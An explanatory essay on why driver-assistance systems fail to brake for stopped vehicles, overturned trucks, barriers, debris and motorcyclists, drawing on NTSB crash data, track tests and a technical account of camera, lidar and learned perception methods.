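On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise in its hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda CR-V on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at 75 mph. Eight days later, another Mach-E using the same mode hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia at 72 mph and pushed it into a stopped Toyota Prius. The two crashes killed three people, none of them in the Fords. In both crashes, neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked.

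The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains part of the failure. Ford had designed its ACC so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow for a vehicle that the sensors had never registered as moving. Ford cited the familiar risk of false alarms from signs and bridges. Below 65 mph, the ACC could slow for such a vehicle, but only if the system had enough confidence that it was a hazard.

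BlueCruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph, but above 65 mph its cruise control was designed not to respond to stopped cars. The posted limit on the San Antonio highway was 70 mph, so a driver travelling at the limit would have been above that threshold. Ford's manual did not mention the 65 mph threshold, and drivers could not have worked it out from the general warning that cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system."

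AEB was still available in both cars, but it depended on fused radar and camera data and required high confidence. Ford told the NTSB it would not expect current systems of this type to respond to a stationary vehicle in conditions like those of the two crashes. The company listed high speed, darkness and nearby vehicles changing lanes among the difficulties. However, its manual described vehicle detection as working for both stationary and moving vehicles, up to the car's maximum speed.

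**San Antonio.** The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for the last 1,300 feet (396 m), or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Investigators concluded that at least some of the Honda's tail, brake and hazard lights were probably on. Another driver had swerved around the Honda, but she was at least five seconds ahead of the Ford and did not block its view, so this crash was not a cut-out.

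Gentle braking at 3 m/s² would have stopped the Ford in about 186 m. The cruise control would therefore have had more than six seconds to recognise the Honda and begin slowing if Ford had allowed it to respond at that speed. Hard braking would have stopped the car in 70 m. According to the car's records, AEB was switched on but never requested braking. The module that should have stored the sensors' detections recorded nothing, so investigators could not tell whether the radar or the camera had detected the Honda.

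The driver was following directions on the central screen. In the last five seconds he looked at the road for no more than 0.4 seconds in total, according to the driver-facing camera. The NTSB named his distraction as the main cause and the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor.

**Philadelphia.** The module worked in this crash, and its data are a rare record of a production system's output before a fatal crash. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford had swerved around the two stopped cars. The module stored data only on the object the system classified as its lead vehicle, five times a second, beginning two seconds before impact.

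| Time before impact | Approximate distance to the Elantra | Lead vehicle reported by the fused radar and camera |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 64 m | Moving vehicle 71 m ahead and 4.7 m to the right |
| 1.8 s | 57 m | Moving vehicle 71 m ahead and 5.1 m to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | 51 to 19 m | None |
| 0.4 s | 15 m | Stationary vehicle |
| 0.2 s | 8 m | Stationary vehicle |

The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis. The system still reported it as the lead vehicle, although it was already in the next lane and slightly farther away than the Elantra, which was stopped in the Ford's lane. For the next second, the system reported no vehicle. It then detected the Elantra with a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and AEB required a 5. The system requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds.

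The camera software reported no threat, although an image saved one second before impact shows a car in the lane. The NTSB thinks the late detection probably came from radar alone, which may not have been enough to trigger emergency braking. This resembles Tesla's account of the Culver City crash, in which AEB also required agreement between two sensors.

Stopping from 71 mph with hard braking takes about 63 m, almost exactly the distance that remained when the recording began. To avoid the collision, the Ford would have had to be braking at full force by then. Braking hard from 1.6 seconds before impact, when the Genesis disappeared from the data, would still have made the crash much less severe by reducing the collision speed to about 31 mph.

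The recording is too short to show when the Genesis changed lanes, so the NTSB could not determine whether this was a cut-out. Without traffic in the way, the Elantra would have been in view for at least 524 feet (160 m), or about five seconds at the Ford's speed. The Ford was travelling at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A car braking hard from 45 mph stops in only 25 m, and at that speed the restriction on stationary vehicles would not have applied.

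The Ford's driver had been drinking and was probably using a phone held in front of the windshield, so the monitoring system classified her as watching the road. This explains why she didn't take over, but it didn't affect what the radar and forward camera detected.

Ford and Tesla used different hardware and software, yet all three cars failed to brake for a stationary vehicle until a collision was unavoidable or had already happened. The two BlueCruise crashes show that the problem was not limited to Tesla, but they are too few to show how often BlueCruise fails or how it compares with Autopilot. In 2019, David Zuby, then chief research officer at IIHS, told Carrier Management that other makers' systems had often failed to respond to queues of stopped traffic during the institute's test drives.

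### Track tests with stopped and revealed cars

Crash investigations are a poor way to compare systems, because the speeds, vehicles and drivers differ every time. Track tests can repeat the same approach with each car. In 2018, Euro NCAP tested ten models with driver assistance, including a Tesla Model S, a Ford Focus and a Toyota Corolla. It found the most challenging tests to be cut-ins, in which another vehicle moves into the lane, and cut-outs, in which the vehicle ahead moves out of it. Several models also struggled with stationary vehicles, and the BMW 5 Series, Mercedes C-Class and Nissan Leaf relied mainly on the driver in these situations.

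Those results come from cars that are now at least eight years old. Euro NCAP has since made the tests part of a graded programme. In its *Assisted Driving Highway Assist Systems Test & Assessment Protocol* (2020), cars approached a stationary target at 70 to 130 km/h (43 to 81 mph) on straight and curved roads. In two further tests, a lead vehicle changed lanes to reveal a stationary target.

Euro NCAP told the trade publication Just Auto that systems in these later rounds generally handled slower and braking vehicles very well, but that not all of them did equally well with stopped ones. The European Transport Safety Council's *"Wide differences" in safety of driver assistance systems says Euro NCAP* describes one car that fell below the minimum standard for safety backup, partly because its ACC performed poorly against stationary vehicles.

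The current version, Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), keeps both cut-outs and adds tests that reveal a stationary motorcyclist. In the faster test, technicians set the cruise control to 90 km/h (56 mph) and its closest following distance. The lead vehicle is large enough to block the view and travels at 70 km/h (43 mph). It starts to change lanes, without signalling, three seconds before it would hit the target. As with the Tesla in Culver City, the set speed is higher than the lead vehicle's speed, so the cruise control can accelerate once that vehicle moves out of the way.

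If the car has settled one second behind the lead vehicle, it is four seconds from the target when the lane change begins. By the formula above, braking at 5 m/s² from 43 mph uses 1.9 of those seconds, which leaves about two for the software to identify the target. The lane change takes around three seconds, so the lead vehicle still hides part of the target during that time. This makes the test demanding, but the car is travelling much more slowly than on a typical American highway.

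A car earns full credit in a cut-out test only if ACC avoids the collision without help from AEB. It earns half credit if ACC slows the car by more than 15 km/h before AEB intervenes, whereas 5 km/h was enough in 2020. For many of the other scenarios, manufacturers supply predicted results and test laboratories check them at selected speeds, but the laboratories run every cut-out test themselves. The NTSB mistakenly describes the revealed vehicle in these tests as moving, but the 2020 and 2026 protocols both specify a stationary one.

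The scoring gives manufacturers only a modest reason to solve the problem. Handling cut-outs that reveal a car earns 1 of the 40 points for vehicle assistance, and handling those that reveal a motorcyclist earns another half point. Handling stationary cars on straight and curved roads earns 2 more. A manufacturer that loses all these points can make up most of them elsewhere, for example with accurate speed-limit displays.

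Euro NCAP is a rating programme, so a car with a poor result can still go on sale. UN Regulation 157 does include a cut-out test, in which the vehicle ahead swerves to avoid a stationary obstacle, but it applies to a higher level of automation than driver assistance. The systems it covers take over the driving in their lane and have to avoid a collision by themselves, because the user need not be watching the road.

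The American ratings that applied when Ford built the two Mach-Es were much less demanding. NHTSA and IIHS tested AEB with a stopped vehicle at no more than 25 mph, while Euro NCAP tested it at up to 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in all three programmes. Its ratings were accurate for the speeds tested, but buyers could not learn from them how the car would respond to a stopped vehicle when travelling at 70 mph.

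### The Chinese highway tests of July 2025

In July 2025, the Chinese car website Dongchedi, owned by TikTok's parent company ByteDance, published a much larger comparison that it had run with the state broadcaster CCTV. According to ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025), Dongchedi tested 36 cars in 15 scenarios based on typical accidents, using mannequins, mock vehicles and surrounding traffic. Six scenarios took place on a highway that Dongchedi had closed for the tests, and nine simulated city driving. The scenarios included sudden lane changes, construction zones and large trucks blocking the way.

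The cars passed 44 of 183 highway runs, or 24 percent, and 103 of 233 city runs, or 44 percent. No car passed every scenario. Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025) reported that Tesla's Model 3 and Model X had the best highway results, each passing five of the six scenarios. The headline of Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) gives 216 crashes, which cannot be right if there were only 183 highway runs and 44 were passes. The number is probably 36 cars multiplied by six scenarios.

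Critics complained that Dongchedi had not controlled the conditions well enough, and some alleged that people had interfered with the cars or blocked their sensors, according to iChongqing. Dongchedi replied that the results applied only to the scenarios tested and did not measure a system's overall ability. Testing in real traffic is more realistic but harder to repeat, because a small difference in the timing of a lane change can leave a car one second to respond instead of two.

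A second weakness is that each car attempted each scenario only once, as iChongqing also reported. A system that succeeds four times out of five would fail at least one of six scenarios about 74 percent of the time, so small differences between cars mean little. Tesla's lead is harder to attribute to luck. If every scenario had a 24 percent pass rate, an average car would pass at least five of the six less than once in 200 tries, and two Teslas did so.

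The overall pass rate of 24 percent is too low to be due to chance. It is evidence that many cars on sale in 2025 still failed in situations a driver could plausibly meet on a highway, although the scenarios were deliberately difficult and do not represent ordinary driving. The rate combines several kinds of hazard, so it does not give a failure rate for stopped vehicles alone.

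## 2018 to 2025: Overturned trucks, barriers and debris

A stopped car resembles the cars in a camera network's training images, but other large objects on the road, such as the roof of an overturned truck or the end of a concrete barrier, rarely or never appear in them. If the software has no category for an object, a clear image of it helps little. From 2018 to 2025, cars using driver assistance hit several such objects, sometimes in daylight with a clear view.

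### How a detector can report nothing

Camera systems in cars have relied heavily on closed-set detectors, neural networks that can detect only the classes of object they were trained on. These classes typically include cars, trucks, buses, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians.

The detector starts with thousands of candidate regions, which are rectangles of different sizes spread across the image. For each region, the network calculates a raw score *s* for every class and one more for "background", meaning none of them. A common formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

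p(k) = e^s(k) / Σ e^s(j)

The sum runs over all the classes, including background. The software keeps a region only if an object class passes a confidence threshold, such as 50 percent, and then removes duplicates. Invented scores show what this can do to a truck lying on its side:

| Region of the image | Truck | Car | Pedestrian | Background | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear of an upright truck | 97% | 2% | under 1% | 1% | Truck |
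| Roof of an overturned truck | 24% | 9% | 1% | 66% | Nothing |

The network learned to associate trucks with tail lamps, a bumper and wheels on the ground. An overturned truck may show its roof, which has none of these, or its underside, which has wheels and axles in the wrong places. The network has no output for a solid object that fits no class, so "background" has to cover both an empty road and a wall across it. Some detectors score each class separately and have no background output, but they can't distinguish the wall from the empty road either if every score is low.

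Training can make this worse, because the network learns to ignore things that look like objects nobody labelled. Annotators draw labelled boxes around the listed objects in the training images, and any region without a box counts as background. Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. If an annotator labelled the overturned truck as a truck, its 24 percent score gives a penalty of 1.43, and training raises the truck score. If nobody labelled it, background counts as the correct answer, so the penalty is only 0.42 and training raises the background score further.

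An overturned truck belongs to a listed class, so more labelled examples should help if engineers can find enough of them. A crash barrier may have no class at all. Adding a barrier class solves the problem for barriers but not for other unlisted objects.

CODA, a 2022 benchmark, contains 1,500 real driving scenes with unusual objects. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets reached an average recall of at most 12.8 percent. Average recall is the share of objects a detector finds, averaged over looser and stricter requirements for how accurately it places a box around each one. Newer detectors probably do better, but the result shows how badly a good detector can perform on types of objects it wasn't trained to recognize.

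Lowering the threshold to 20 percent would make the software report the roof in the table as a truck, but it would also cause false alarms from many shadows and road signs. Radar cannot easily compensate for the camera's miss, because the overturned truck is stationary and many systems brake hard only if both sensors detect an obstacle.

### The crash barrier at Mountain View

On the morning of 23 March 2018, a 2017 Tesla Model X was travelling south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot engaged. It steered into the gore, the paved triangle between the highway and a left-hand exit, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at 71 mph. The driver died. Eleven days earlier, another car had crushed the barrier's crash attenuator, a metal cushion that collapses to absorb an impact.

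The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) contains the car's log. The last column below, added here, shows what hard braking at 8 m/s² could have achieved from each point.

| Time before impact | Distance | Speed | Event | Result of hard braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 s | 171 m | 64 mph | Autopilot steers left toward the gore | Stops with ample room |
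| 3.9 s | 114 m | 62 mph | Cruise control loses the vehicle ahead and starts to accelerate | Stops about 66 m short |
| 1.9 s | 58 m | 65 mph | Car still accelerating | Stops about 5 m short |
| 0.9 s | 28 m | 68 mph | Car still accelerating | Hits at about 49 mph |

The car gave no collision warning and did not brake. Two separate perception failures led to the crash, the first in lane detection. The line on the right side of the gore was worn, and Tesla's engineers suspected that the software had briefly lost track of the lane or had followed the stronger line on the left. On two earlier trips in the log, Autopilot steered left, apparently near the same place, and the driver corrected it within two seconds. On the day of the crash, he was probably playing a game on his phone.

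The second failure was that nothing stopped the car once it was in the gore. The NTSB concluded that the collision avoidance systems "were not designed to, and did not, detect the crash attenuator". Tesla had designed them for slow, stopped and braking vehicles ahead in the same lane. The crushed attenuator, the two traffic cones beside it and the plastic barricade lying in front of it did not look like vehicles.

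Glare is an unlikely explanation. The sun was 26 degrees above the horizon and slightly to the left, and investigators who drove the route found the lines easy to see. The board could not determine exactly how the light affected the camera, but it based its finding about the barrier on the system's design.

The same report compared Mountain View with the crashes at Williston, Culver City and Delray Beach. In all four, the car faced a shape different from the vehicle targets used in testing. The board recommended that NHTSA add traffic safety hardware, the sides of crossing vehicles and other common shapes to its tests. It also found that the Mountain View driver would most likely have survived if California had repaired the attenuator in time.

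### Overturned trucks in Taiwan and California

The next two cases involved trucks, but there is much less evidence about the software. On 1 June 2020, a delivery truck overturned on National Highway 1 in Taiwan at 6:35 a.m., according to Taiwan News' *Video shows Tesla on autopilot slam into truck on Taiwan highway* (2020). Several minutes later, a Tesla Model 3 drove into the truck's roof. LADbible reported that the crash happened at 6:44 and that the car was travelling at 68 mph. A car braking hard from that speed takes 58 m to stop.

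Traffic cameras filmed the crash. The truck lay across two of three lanes, and its driver stood by the central barrier, waving at the approaching car. Fox News' *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (2020) describes another vehicle slowing and driving around the truck, so another driver evidently recognised the obstacle in time.

The Tesla's driver said Autopilot was on, according to The Drive's *Autopilot Blamed for Tesla's Crash Into Overturned Truck*, but the video does not show whether it was. The car appears to slow only an instant before impact, with a puff of smoke. Futurism reported a suggestion that automatic emergency braking was responsible, but the driver told police that he had tried to brake himself. Without the car's log, either could explain the smoke.

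At about 2:30 a.m. on 5 May 2021, a Tesla Model 3 hit an overturned tractor-trailer on a freeway in Fontana, California. The crash killed the Tesla's driver, Steven Hendrickson, and injured the truck driver and a motorist who had stopped to help. The truck had been on its side for five minutes and blocked two lanes, according to the highway patrol report cited by Reuters.

The California Highway Patrol said on 13 May that Autopilot had been engaged, but said a day later that this was unconfirmed (InsideEVs, *CHP Said Autopilot Was Engaged In Fatal Tesla Crash, Denied It Later*). Insurance Journal's *California Crash Victim Posted Videos Riding in Tesla on Autopilot* (2021) reported that Hendrickson had posted videos of himself in the car with his hands off the wheel. The videos were evidence of his habits, but could not show whether Autopilot was engaged on the night of the crash.

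### What the Wall Street Journal recovered

The Wall Street Journal reported in a 2024 video investigation of Autopilot crashes that Hendrickson's car was on Autopilot (a transcript is on the language-learning site VoiceTube). Tesla said the car had warned him 19 times to keep his hands on the wheel and had begun braking before the impact.

The Journal obtained video and partial data from the crash and showed them to outside experts, who suggested that Tesla had not trained its network on pictures of an overturned double trailer and that the truck's lights were in unusual positions. Their explanation fits how a closed-set detector works, but it is an inference, because they did not have the network's class scores or training images. Darkness could also have contributed.

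Tesla's statement that the car braked does not contradict them. If the brakes began slowing the car half a second before impact, they would have reduced its speed by only about 9 mph. The statement makes it less likely that the car never detected the truck, and a very late detection fits both accounts better.

The stronger evidence about perception comes from another crash near Los Angeles in 2021, for which the Journal obtained raw data from the car's own computer through an anonymous hacker. A crashed pickup truck was standing on the road. One of the Tesla's cameras registered it when it came into view, but another did not. The system failed to recognise the truck as the car approached, and the car hit it at full speed. The data do not show why only one of the two cameras registered the truck.

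John Bernal, who used to label images for Tesla, gave the Journal one possible reason. He said the cameras were poorly calibrated, so a vehicle positioned correctly in one camera's image could be six feet too far forward or back in another. Tesla had dismissed Bernal in 2022 after he posted videos of Autopilot failures. His account is specific and technically plausible, but it comes from one former employee and does not establish the cause of the pickup crash.

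The Journal also matched Tesla's redacted federal reports to state crash reports, as Electrek later did with local news, and reconstructed 222 of more than 1,000 crashes. In 31 of them, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to stop or yield for an obstacle ahead, and in 44 the car veered suddenly. The failures to stop accounted for the most serious injuries and deaths in this group. The Journal could match only these 222 crashes, so they may not be typical of the rest.

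Federal regulators focused on the driver. When NHTSA closed its main Autopilot investigation in 2024, it listed 467 crashes and 14 deaths. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a recall that Tesla filed in December 2023 for every model with Autopilot, because the system's controls could be insufficient in some circumstances. Keeping drivers attentive reduces the harm from a perception failure, but it does not make the car better at detecting an overturned truck.

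### Xiaomi's SU7 and a construction barrier

On 29 March 2025, three students died when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, China. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, Xiaomi's Level 2 highway system. It was travelling at 116 km/h (72 mph) before the crash, according to AFP's *Fatal Xiaomi crash raises questions about assisted driving tech in China* (2025).

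Most of what is publicly known comes from Xiaomi's own account. Zhang (2025) reports in *Xiaomi Auto Denies Claims 'Spontaneous Combustion' Caused Fire* that roadworks had closed the carriageway, and barriers diverted traffic to the opposite side. The system detected an obstacle, issued a warning and began to slow the car. About a second later the driver took over, braked and steered, and the car hit the concrete at about 97 km/h (60 mph). Fortune (2025) adds that the car had earlier issued alerts because the driver was apparently not holding the wheel.

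According to KrASIA, Xiaomi's logs recorded the obstacle warning two seconds before impact, when KrASIA estimated that the car was 60 to 130 m from the barrier. The upper end of that range cannot be right, because a car travelling at 116 km/h covers only 64 m in two seconds. Stopping from that speed with hard braking takes 65 m, so the warning came too late to prevent the collision even if the car had braked fully at once. If full braking had begun one second after the warning, the car would still have hit the barrier at about 82 km/h (51 mph). Its actual deceleration works out to an average of 2.6 m/s², which is gentle braking.

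Xiaomi said AEB on this version of the car worked from 8 to 135 km/h and detected vehicles, pedestrians and two-wheelers. It did not respond to traffic cones, water-filled barriers, rocks or animals. The company said comparable systems from other manufacturers worked similarly. The car's speed was therefore well within AEB's range, but the obstacle was apparently not a type of object the system responded to.

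Xiaomi's highway system detected an obstacle, but late, whereas the collision systems in the Mountain View crash detected nothing. Xiaomi's AEB, which could have braked hardest, did not cover that kind of object. An engineer quoted by KrASIA said lidar would have helped because it detects objects earlier. That is reasonable for a large barrier, but nobody has shown how much earlier lidar would have detected this one.

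In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a recall of 116,887 standard Xiaomi SU7s. Yicai's *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks* describes defects in how the cars recognize, warn of and handle "certain extreme and special scenarios" with the highway system on. Xiaomi issued a wireless software update to address the defects, according to Jiemian's *Xiaomi recalls 116,887 SU7 EVs over highway assist safety risk*. The regulator's wording is too general to show whether AEB now brakes for construction barriers.

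### Debris on a coast-to-coast drive

In September 2025, two Tesla enthusiasts set out from San Diego to cross the United States in a Model Y on Full Self-Driving (Supervised). After about 60 miles, the car ran over a piece of metal in its lane, damaging the suspension. In their video, they notice the object well before the car reaches it, but the driver does not intervene in time.

The video does not show whether the software failed to detect the object, misclassified it as a mark on the road or estimated that it was low enough to drive over. Each error has a different remedy. The car should always brake or steer to avoid a large barrier, but with a small object it has to estimate height and hardness from a few pixels, and swerving around a harmless one can cause a crash.

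### Detecting where the road is free

Software can learn what a clear road looks like instead of listing everything a car might hit. A segmentation network labels every pixel, for example as "road" or "not road". The software then searches each column of pixels from the bottom up for the first one that is not road, and these pixels mark the boundary of the drivable space. An overturned truck interrupts the road even if the network cannot identify it.

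Tesla released a function of this kind in June 2018, three months after the Mountain View crash. According to the NTSB report, "Drivable Space" used the camera without radar. As the car neared the end of the free space, it sounded a chime and applied maximum braking. The warning came up to 2.5 seconds before a collision. At 70 mph, a car must start braking hard just under two seconds before a collision to avoid it, so even the earliest warning left only about half a second to spare. Tesla said the function was mainly meant to alert drivers and make crashes less severe.

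The Tesla crashes in Taiwan and Fontana happened after this update, and each car may have braked just before impact. That would be consistent with detecting a boundary very late, but the public evidence doesn't show which function, if any, applied the brakes in either crash.

Segmentation has its own blind spots. A smooth grey barrier can resemble asphalt, while a wet patch or a hard shadow can look like the end of the road. Distance is also difficult to judge. Software can calculate it from how far below the horizon the boundary appears:

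Z = f · H / y

Here *H* is the height of the camera, *f* its focal length in pixels and *y* the number of pixels below the horizon. For a camera 1.4 m above the road with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a boundary 100 m away is only 28 pixels below the horizon. If the car's nose dips or rises by half a degree and the software does not correct for it, the estimate can range from about 62 m to more than 260 m.

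### Occupancy networks

An occupancy network divides the space around the car into small boxes called voxels and combines image features from all the cameras to estimate the probability that each voxel contains something. Some versions also predict how the contents are moving. Planning software can avoid occupied voxels without knowing whether the object is a truck or a barrier.

The training labels can come from lidar or from a three-dimensional reconstruction of the recorded drive. Once the car has passed an object, the recording includes close views of it, so the reconstruction shows what was there in earlier frames, when the object was still far away. Nobody has to name the object, so the network is not trained to treat everything unlabelled as background. Tesla presented an occupancy network for its cars in 2022.

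Public benchmarks are a poor guide to how well this works on a highway. Occ3D-nuScenes, a widely used one, has voxels 40 cm wide and covers only 40 m in each direction. At 70 mph a car crosses 40 m in 1.3 seconds and needs 61 m to stop, so a perfect score is no evidence that the car could avoid a stationary object at that speed.

The usual score is an average over object classes of the number of voxels where prediction and truth agree, divided by the number that either marks as filled. If the network places a thin barrier one voxel (40 cm) too far away, the predicted and real barriers don't overlap and the barrier adds nothing to the score, although the error hardly matters for braking. Missing a small piece of debris barely changes the score, because debris fills far fewer voxels than road surface and buildings do.

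The method can also miss small objects, because a box 20 cm high can fall in the same layer of voxels as the road. A grid that extends 150 m ahead and is 80 m wide and 6.4 m high needs about 1.2 million voxels if each is 40 cm across. With 10 cm voxels, it needs about 77 million, so designers typically use fine voxels only where they need them.

A camera-based occupancy network still learns to infer depth from appearance, so an unfamiliar surface can mislead it. It can also mark a cloud of steam as occupied space. Training labels derived from lidar may contain the same error, because steam also reflects lidar pulses.

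### Measuring depth with cameras and lidar

Two cameras side by side can measure distance without recognising anything. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and this shift gives its distance:

Z = f · B / d

where *B* is the distance between the cameras and *d* the shift in pixels. With cameras 30 cm apart and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an object 100 m away produces a shift of 6 pixels. A matching error of a quarter of a pixel changes the estimate by about 4 m, which is acceptable for braking.

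Distinguishing a low object from a mark on the road requires more precision. From a camera 1.4 m above the road, the top edge of a 20 cm box 100 m away lines up with a point on the road 117 m away. Their shifts differ by only 0.86 pixels. If heat or vibration turns one camera by a twentieth of a degree, its image moves by about 1.7 pixels, twice the difference the software must measure. Software can correct such errors by continually recalibrating the cameras, so Bernal's claim about calibration would matter if it is right.

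A single camera can also use motion to estimate the time to collision. An obstacle's image grows as the car approaches, and dividing the image's width by its rate of growth gives the time remaining. At 70 mph, a 60 cm object 100 m away is 12 pixels wide and grows by only 0.4 pixels in a tenth of a second, so the estimate is imprecise at the range where the car needs it.

Lidar measures distance directly. The table assumes a sensor that sends out a pulse every 0.1 degrees, both horizontally and vertically. It compares the side of an overturned truck, 10 m long and 2.5 m high, with a piece of tyre 60 cm wide and 20 cm high.

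| Distance | Truck: camera pixels | Truck: lidar points | Tyre: camera pixels | Tyre: lidar points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 400 × 100 | about 3,300 | 24 × 8 | about 16 |
| 100 m | 200 × 50 | about 820 | 12 × 4 | about 4 |
| 150 m | 133 × 33 | about 370 | 8 × 3 | about 2 |

Eight hundred lidar points rising from the road are strong evidence of an obstacle, whatever its shape. A simple rule to brake for such a cluster needs no training images, which is the best argument for adding lidar to prevent crashes like those in Taiwan, Fontana and Anhui. Four points from a tyre are much weaker evidence, and there may be fewer than four because black rubber absorbs much of the light.

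Lidar also returns points from things a car could safely drive through, such as exhaust vapour, road spray and an empty plastic bag. Software can check whether the points scatter and change shape between scans, as they do in vapour, but a bag may keep its shape until the car is close. Lidar does not guarantee good performance either. In the Chinese track tests of 2025, two Teslas that relied on cameras had the best highway results.

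### Anomaly detection

Anomaly detection measures how poorly part of an image fits the known classes, to catch objects that a closed-set detector may miss. In the simplest version, the software flags a pixel if no class receives a high raw score. Other versions train the network on road scenes with unrelated objects pasted in, so that it learns to score unfamiliar things as anomalies.

SegmentMeIfYouCan, a public benchmark introduced in 2021, includes a set of images of obstacles on roads. One of its measures is the share of ordinary pixels that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to detect 95 percent of obstacle pixels. The best published methods wrongly flag a few in every thousand.

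That is impressive, but still too many false detections for emergency braking. If the road fills 500,000 pixels of an image and the method wrongly flags two in every thousand, it produces 1,000 false pixels per image, while the piece of tyre at 100 m covers only about 48. Requiring flagged pixels to form a compact patch and persist over several images removes much of the noise, but manhole covers, asphalt repairs and fallen leaves pass both checks.

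Detecting anomalies in lidar data is less mature. Spotting the Unexpected, a dataset published in 2025, labels unusual objects on the road point by point at different distances, and the first methods adapted to it performed poorly. This is partly because lidar points are sparse, and a few returns from debris look much like a few from a kerb or a bump.

Even a perfect anomaly detector would only identify which objects are unusual, not which are dangerous. A mattress and a large sheet of paper are both rare on a highway, but only the mattress justifies hard braking.

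### Vision-language models

Vision-language models learn from very large collections of images and text, which include many pictures of overturned trucks. These models can be used for open-vocabulary detection. The software converts a region of the image and a phrase such as "truck lying on its side" into lists of numbers, and reports a match if the lists are similar. Engineers can add a new kind of object by writing a phrase instead of labelling thousands of images, but the software still misses objects that match none of its phrases.

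Larger models can describe a whole scene in words and suggest what to do. Context helps them when geometry alone doesn't show whether the car should stop for an object. For example, steam from a manhole and a bag drifting in the wind both take up space, but a model that recognises them can recommend continuing.

These models are less suited to detecting distant debris. Shrinking an image from 1,920 to 448 pixels across to save computing time reduces the piece of tyre at 100 m from 12 pixels to fewer than 3. At 70 mph, the car also travels 31 m while a model takes one second to answer. Developers can let a fast detector handle emergency braking while the language model reviews the scene more slowly, but the fast detector must still catch whatever appears suddenly.

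Their errors can also be hard to notice. DriveBench, a 2025 benchmark, tested 12 vision-language models on driving questions and found that they often gave plausible answers even when the images were degraded or missing. They relied on general knowledge and hints in the question. A model that relied on the fact that roads are usually clear would be correct almost every time but would miss an overturned truck.

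## 2022 to 2026: Motorcyclists struck from behind at night

In July and August 2022, three motorcyclists died in the early hours in crashes involving Teslas on Autopilot. One turned out to be a different kind of crash, and investigators have not published what the software detected in any of them. A motorcycle should be an easier case for driver assistance than an overturned truck, because detectors have a class for motorcycles, it travels along the lane at the speed of traffic, and its tail lamp is lit at night.

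### The crashes of 2022

A similar crash had happened in Norway in July 2016, when a Model S on Autopilot hit a motorcycle from behind and seriously injured the rider, according to Cycle Gear's *Study* (2018).

At 4:47 a.m. on 7 July 2022, a Tesla Model Y hit a Yamaha V-Star in the carpool lane of State Route 91 in Riverside, California. Police first said that the motorcycle was ahead of the car when the two collided and the rider came off, according to AP's *US agency probes Tesla crashes that killed 2 motorcyclists* (2022). The California Highway Patrol later told CNN that the rider had already hit a dividing wall and fallen, and that the Tesla hit the motorcycle lying on the road but not the rider (McFarland, *Tesla Autopilot’s safety questioned after latest fatal motorcycle crash*).

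In August the police had not confirmed that Autopilot was on, but McFarland reported in October that it was. If the software missed anything in Riverside, it missed a low object on a dark road, so the crash is more like the debris cases than those in which a car runs down a rider. A car braking hard from 65 mph, at 8 m/s², needs 53 m to stop, which is roughly as far as low-beam headlamps light a dark object well.

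**Draper.** At 1:09 a.m. on 24 July, a 2020 Model 3 ran into the back of a Harley-Davidson in the carpool lane of Interstate 15 near Draper, Utah, and killed its rider, Landon Embry. The Tesla's driver told police that Autopilot was on, and the police said he had not seen the motorcycle. Common Tread's *Federal officials investigating two recent crashes involving Teslas that killed motorcyclists* (2022) adds that the sensors apparently had not detected it. That is an inference from the collision, and a car that detected the motorcycle but wrongly placed it in the next lane would also have hit it.

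At 2:11 a.m. on 26 August 2022, another Model 3 ran into the back of a Kawasaki Vulcan S in Boca Raton, Florida, and killed Ingrid Noon. RideApart's *Tesla Autopilot Involvement Suspected In Third Motorcyclist Death In 2022* identifies the two vehicles. The sheriff's office said the Tesla's driver was impaired, and federal crash data published that October recorded Autopilot as engaged.

Crashes into moving motorcycles need a different explanation from crashes into stopped cars. The police statements on the crash near Draper do not include the speeds, but if the motorcycle was travelling at 65 mph and the Tesla at 75 mph, the gap was closing at only 4.5 m/s. The car would have taken 22 seconds to close the last 100 m, and hard braking would have matched the motorcycle's speed in about half a second. A system that fails with that much time and braking power either misses the motorcycle in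 image after image or detects it and classifies it as out of the way. A much faster car would have had less time.

### Deaths in 2024 and 2025

In April 2024, a 2022 Model S hit and killed a motorcyclist near Seattle. ABC News' *US road safety agency will look into fatal crash near Seattle* reported that the Washington State Patrol found from the car's event-data recorder that Full Self-Driving was in use. The recorder is better evidence of this than the driver's account in the Draper crash. But the Seattle crash happened in mid-afternoon, so darkness cannot explain it. The driver told police he had been looking at his phone.

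On 23 July 2025, a Tesla Model X and a three-wheeled motorcycle collided at an intersection in Moraine, Ohio, and the rider died. Local news reports called the car a sedan and did not mention driver assistance. Electrek's *A Tesla killed a motorcyclist on Autopilot/FSD, Tesla’s own data confirms* (2026) matched the crash to a federal report in which Tesla marked its system as "Verified Engaged", gave a pre-crash speed of 49 mph and redacted the narrative.

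The Moraine crash is a weak match for the pattern of Teslas hitting motorcycles, although Electrek says it fits. It happened at an intersection at about 8:15 p.m. in July, before sunset. If the motorcycle was crossing or turning, the software also had to predict its path, as with the trucks in Florida. The public record does not show who had the right of way.

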